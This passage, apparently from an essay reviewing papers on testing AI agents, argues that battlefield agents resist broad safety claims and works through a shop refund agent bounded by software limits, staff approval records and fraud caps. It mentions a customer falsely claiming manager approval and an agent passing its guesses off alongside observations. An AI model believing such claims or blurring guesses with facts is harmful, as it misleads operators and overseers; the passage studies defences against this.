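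One assumption is that testers can sort actions into classes. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent recommends moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also moving the unit that protects the main force, an hour before that force attacks. A tester might put these actions in the same class because both move a unit, and then test only the harmless one.

Agents can also break the assumption that testers know the inputs in advance. An agent that tracks ships at sea, for example, chooses which sensors to consult, so it partly determines the inputs it will be judged on. It also passes its own guesses to the next shift along with real observations. An officer who can't tell them apart may treat a guess as an observation, and nothing prompts a new test because the software version hasn't changed.

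Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They ran no tests on agents, and their public sources may leave out solutions in classified programmes. But the argument that nobody can list a battlefield's conditions in advance doesn't depend on agent tests or classified sources.

An operator can still choose a narrower job for the agent. Richard and colleagues accept a version of this. They think that once the methods mature, developers could support claims about a limited mission, about rules that software enforces during operation, or about how much results vary between runs. Some of the evidence would have to come from use, and each result would need an expiry date and someone responsible for it. In their review, Hong and colleagues found verifiable rules for all of an agent's tasks only where the job was narrow, which also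 supports choosing a narrower job.

Giving an agent a narrow job makes it safer only if a program can limit the harm of each permitted action. When a shop's agent issues a $40 refund, the shop loses at most $40, no matter who asked for it or what they told the model. The harm from ordering an army unit to move has no similar limit, because the same command can be routine in one place and disastrous in another. A list of permitted commands would therefore protect the shop much better than it would protect the army.

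### A refund agent with a payment limit

The shop's $50 limit resembles a constraint that Hong and colleagues mention, that "refunds above $50 require approval". Let *x* be the refund the agent wants to issue, *r* the amount already refunded on the order and *p* the price paid. The payment service issues the refund only if this is true:

(the customer is logged in) and (the order is theirs) and (*r* + *x* ≤ *p*) and (*r* + *x* ≤ 50 or staff have approved)

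Suppose a customer asks for $40 back on a $120 order. Nothing has been refunded yet, so the service pays. The customer then asks for another $40. The amount already refunded plus the new request, *r* + *x*, is now $80, so the case goes to staff. If the rule had only limited *x* to $50, three refunds of $40 would have returned the whole $120 without anyone's approval.

The customer might write that a manager has already approved the money. The model may treat this as true, but the payment service checks for an approval record that only staff can create. The service also has to lock the order while it checks and pays. Otherwise it could read *r* as 0 for two simultaneous conversations and pay $40 in each.

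A thief with 500 stolen accounts could still take $25,000 by claiming a $50 refund on each. The shop therefore limits refunds made without staff approval to $5,000 a day, after which every case goes to staff. But a thief who reaches that limit by noon delays honest customers' refunds for the rest of the day.

None of these checks can establish whether a vase arrived broken. The shop needs evidence for that judgement, and it can use the formula from *READY or Not* to calculate the combined reliability of the agent and staff. Suppose the agent handles 80% of requests alone and gets 97% of them right, and staff get 92% of the rest right. The combined reliability is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 96%. If the target is 95%, a test on 250 past requests isn't enough, because the lower bound on combined reliability is below 94%. With 2,000 requests and the same success rates, the lower bound is just above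 95%.

The software limits still matter after the agent qualifies, because next month's fraud may not resemble past requests. If the agent handles 8,000 requests a month on its own and gets 3% wrong, it makes 240 mistakes. Some of these are refusals that hurt honest customers, but even if all 240 were payments, the shop would lose at most $12,000. The daily limit still applies if a new trick makes the agent wrong far more often.

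*READY or Not* distinguishes later changes to the arrangement by how they affect the existing evidence. If staff wages rise, the shop can recalculate the best threshold from its existing results. If it changes its definition of a correct refund, it can grade the saved conversations again, provided they contain everything the new definition requires. But if the shop wants to raise the limit to $200, it first has to test the agent on the larger claims the agent would decide on its own. The shop also has to repeat the tests if it gives the agent a tool for changing delivery addresses, even if the refund rules stay the same. That tool would need its own limits, because the $50 rule wouldn't stop a thief from redirecting a $900 parcel.
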